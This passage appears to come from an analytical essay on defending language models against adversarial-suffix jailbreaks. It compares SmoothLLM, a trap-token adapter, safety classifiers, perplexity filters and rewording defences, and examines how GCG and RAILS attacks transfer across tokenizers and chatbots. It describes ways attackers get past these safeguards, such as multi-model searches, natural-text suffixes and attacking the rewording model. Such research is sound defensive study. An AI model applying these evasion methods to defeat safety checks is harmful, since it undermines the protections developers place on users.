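They also tried to attack their own defence. GCG can't calculate gradients through random character changes, so they ran it on a substitute that averages over changes to tokens, then used the resulting suffixes on the real defence. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones, but that may only mean the substitute was poor. A search that needs no gradients, like RAILS, could score altered copies of each candidate directly, though using ten copies per candidate would take ten times as many model runs.

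SmoothLLM also works much better against some attacks than others. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, tested it against five attacks on three open models. It lowered the average success rate from 53% to 23% and added an average delay of 39 seconds. On Vicuna 13B, it cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 2% but AutoDAN's only from 49% to 46%, probably because AutoDAN's more natural prompts survive most character changes. The researchers were promoting a competing defence, but the pattern fits the voting calculation.

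### An adapter that keeps the tokenizer

The defence in *TrapSuffix* appears to be the same one that *Snare* describes. It keeps the original weights and tokenizer and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights of about 16 MB. The training data contains harmful requests followed by random strings, some of which include tokens from a list of rare "trap" strings. Training makes a suffix search score these tokens as progress, but the resulting suffixes are meant to lead to harmless answers. A search should then either stall or produce a suffix that the defender can recognise by its trap tokens.

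Du and colleagues report that suffixes found on the three base models never succeeded on the adapted versions, while suffixes found on the adapted versions had limited success on some of the base models. However, Du and colleagues count an attack as a failure if its suffix contains a trap token, even when the answer is harmful. Across the five attacks, the adapted models gave 124 harmful answers, 109 of them to suffixes with trap tokens. The attack used in the transfer test has a reported success rate of zero on the adapted models, although it drew harmful answers in 91 of its 300 attempts, or about 30%.

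This rule probably has less effect on transfer from base to adapted models, because a search on an ordinary model is not especially likely to select trap tokens. The drop to zero in that direction is therefore probably mostly real. The paper's claim of an average success rate "below 0.01%" is wrong, because its detailed results average about 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%.

The adapter changes only part of the attention layers, so the base and adapted models have the same vocabulary, merge rules and embeddings. A suffix enters both networks as the same vectors but fails on the adapted one. Random splitting changes the vectors but not the network, and about half of the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still worked. Changing the weights can therefore block a suffix more completely than changing the split, at least when the weight change is designed to disrupt suffixes.

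Their result also suggests that a small amount of targeted training may be enough to weaken the transfer of attacks between otherwise similar models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the adapter lowered the three models' scores by only 0.7 to 4.2 points, so the adapted models probably still represent harmless prompts much as before. Angell and colleagues found no pair of highly similar models with weak transfer, but none of their 20 models had an adapter of this kind.

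The defence also held in a test of GCG on Qwen 2.5 7B with 25 requests, where the attacker knew all the trap strings and searched for much longer than usual. But in a related test, also on 25 requests, GCG succeeded only four times (16%) without any defence, so a fall to zero could be chance.

The adapter protects only the model that has it. Suffixes found on the ordinary Qwen model worked on 25% of requests to Yi 1.5 9B, a model from another company, and those found on the adapted Qwen worked on 51%.

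### A separate check inside one product

Many products add safeguards outside the main model, such as a classifier that checks the user's input or the model's answer. Angell and colleagues argue that reliable safety requires such external checks. Their experiments showed that an attacker can train a stand-in model on a target model's harmless answers and use it to find better attacks on the target. They conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable to this method, however much developers strengthen them.

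In their view, an external classifier has other advantages. Developers can inspect and update it without retraining the main model. It also takes over part of preventing harm, so the main model doesn't have to balance that against being helpful. And it can examine a finished answer, which may be easier than making sure the model never writes a harmful one.

Angell and colleagues did not test a classifier, so their experiments support the criticism of built-in safeguards better than the proposed remedy. An attacker's stand-in for the main model doesn't copy the classifier, which helps the defender. But most such classifiers are also language models trained on similar text. If similar models share weaknesses, a classifier that closely resembles the main model may fail on the same inputs. That is a reason to choose a different network for the classifier, which will often have a different tokenizer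 too.

Existing classifiers vary widely in how well they block attacks. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, checking inputs with Llama Guard lowered the attacks' average success rate from 53% to 26%, while two other classifiers, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, lowered it to about zero. WildGuard added around two seconds of delay and needed 29 GB of memory. None of the five attacks targeted the classifiers, so these results are little evidence of how the classifiers would perform against an attacker who knows which one a product uses. The classifiers also differ in their training, and no published test appears to vary only the tokenizer.

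Against an ordinary suffix, giving the classifier a different tokenizer from the main model should do little harm and may help. The request itself remains in plain English, and the classifier only has to recognise it. To get past both models, the suffix has to make the main model comply and also cause the classifier to miss the request, though the classifier may split the suffix into different tokens.

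A mismatch matters more when the attacker breaks up the important words, because the attack then succeeds if the main model recognises a word that the classifier misses. If each model recognises 60% of the altered words, this happens for 24% of them (0.6 × 0.4) when the models recognise words independently, and for none when they recognise the same words. Two models that receive the same pieces may be more likely to recognise the same words, so a shared tokenizer could be safer in this case. Checking the main model's answer as well would reduce the problem, because it usually replies in normal spelling.

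If the classifier's tokenizer differs from the main model's, the developer also has to pass the classifier text rather than token IDs, which removes any unusual split in the input. A developer whose two models share a tokenizer can get the same benefit by always passing text.

Simpler checks depend on the tokenizer too. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how unpredictable a text is and blocks it if the score is too high. The score is an average over tokens:

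log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × [ log p(*x*₁) + log p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log p(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) ]

Suppose the logarithms in the brackets add up to −60 for a gibberish string. The score is 3 if the filter's tokenizer splits the string into 20 tokens, and 2 if it splits the string into 30 tokens with the same total. A filter therefore needs a threshold set for its own tokenizer.

Jain and colleagues found that such a filter caught nearly all of their GCG suffixes but also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts on average, depending on the version. Searches that produce more natural text weaken this protection. Nurlanov and colleagues tested a filter strict enough to block 5% of real users' prompts. With that filter in place, RAILS still succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG.

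*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) also raises the concern that defences relying on an additional model give attackers another target. Jain and colleagues tested such a defence by having GPT-3.5 reword each prompt before passing it to Vicuna. This lowered the success rate of their suffixes from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. But when they used Llama 2 for the rewording, they found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. This attack required the rewording model's weights, and Jain and colleagues expect it to be much harder without them.

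### Do different products fail together?

If every chatbot had the same weakness, one attack could work on all of them. Using different tokenizers might prevent this if each chatbot then failed on different requests. This could matter because attacks already transfer between models. For one set of source models, Nurlanov and colleagues report transfer rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5, 12.2% on GPT-4 and 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

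If the three models failed independently, the share of requests on which all of them failed would be

0.829 × 0.122 × 0.512 = 0.052, or 5.2%

At the other extreme, the failures could be fully nested, so that every request that broke GPT-4 also broke the other two. All three would then fail on 12.2% of requests. Independence would more than halve the rate of joint failure, but it would also make it more likely that at least one model failed:

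| How the failures relate | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| Fully nested | 12.2% | 82.9% |

An attacker who only wants an answer needs one chatbot to give it, and so would benefit if chatbots failed independently. Shared failures matter more when the same text can reach many products at once, for example through a web page that AI agents from several companies read.

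Nurlanov and colleagues don't report the joint rate, so their results can't show whether the failures are closer to independent or nested. Of the 41 requests they tested, all three models would fail on about two if the failures were independent and on five if they were nested. The true number could also be zero. Their paper includes two examples in which the same suffix got all three models to answer the request, but it doesn't say which source models produced those suffixes.

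Knowing the joint rate would help despite the small sample. If all five requests that broke GPT-4 had also broken the other two models, it would be hard to defend independence, which would produce that result only about 1% of the time. A count of two or three would be much less informative. Some overlap is likely in any case, because some requests are easier to get answered on almost any model.

The reported rates also count a request as broken if any of up to 20 suffixes worked. Two models could therefore fail on the same request because of different suffixes, so the share of requests on which a single suffix works against every model may be well below the joint rate. Publishing the outcome for every request and suffix would let readers calculate both figures.

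GPT-3.5 failed on 34 of the 41 requests and Gemini, which has a different tokenizer, failed on 21. Even without the joint rate, these totals show that at least 14 requests (34%) broke both models, because 34 and 21 add up to 14 more than 41. GPT-4 has the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5 but failed on only five requests, so it withstood at least 29 of the 34 that broke GPT-3.5.

Tokenizers are also less diverse than the number of companies in a market suggests. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen come from three developers but split these suffixes almost identically. Models trained on each other's answers, or on safety data with the same gaps, may share weaknesses even if their tokenizers differ.

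### Can one search cover several tokenizers?

Even when tokenizers differ, an attacker can look for text that works under several of them. RAILS does this by summing the losses from several source models, which don't need to share a vocabulary. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the target splits text, so keeping a tokenizer secret would offer little protection.

Searching across more models takes more compute. With three source models, each candidate must be scored three times, and Nurlanov and colleagues also ran these searches for more rounds than their single-model searches. Together, these require roughly five times as many model runs. The extra compute comes from the number of models, since three models with the same tokenizer would require just as many scores per candidate.

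How hard it is to find a suffix also depends more on the network than on the vocabulary. RAILS needed an average of 12 rounds to find its first working suffix on Vicuna and 173 on Llama 2, although the two share a tokenizer. On Qwen and Llama 3, which have different tokenizers, it needed 22 and 61.

Jain and colleagues argue that a defence is worth having if it greatly increases the computing an attacker needs, even if it can't stop every attack. They estimate that GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computing as an attack on an image model. A fivefold increase is small by comparison, but it could still deter someone with few resources, particularly if each new request needs its own search.

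A broader search doesn't guarantee success on a resistant target. Nurlanov and colleagues succeeded on at most 22% of requests to GPT-4, whichever models they searched on. Some of those models split text almost exactly as GPT-4 does, so the tokenizer is unlikely to be the obstacle. GPT-4's resistance more likely comes from its training or from filters its developer has placed around it.
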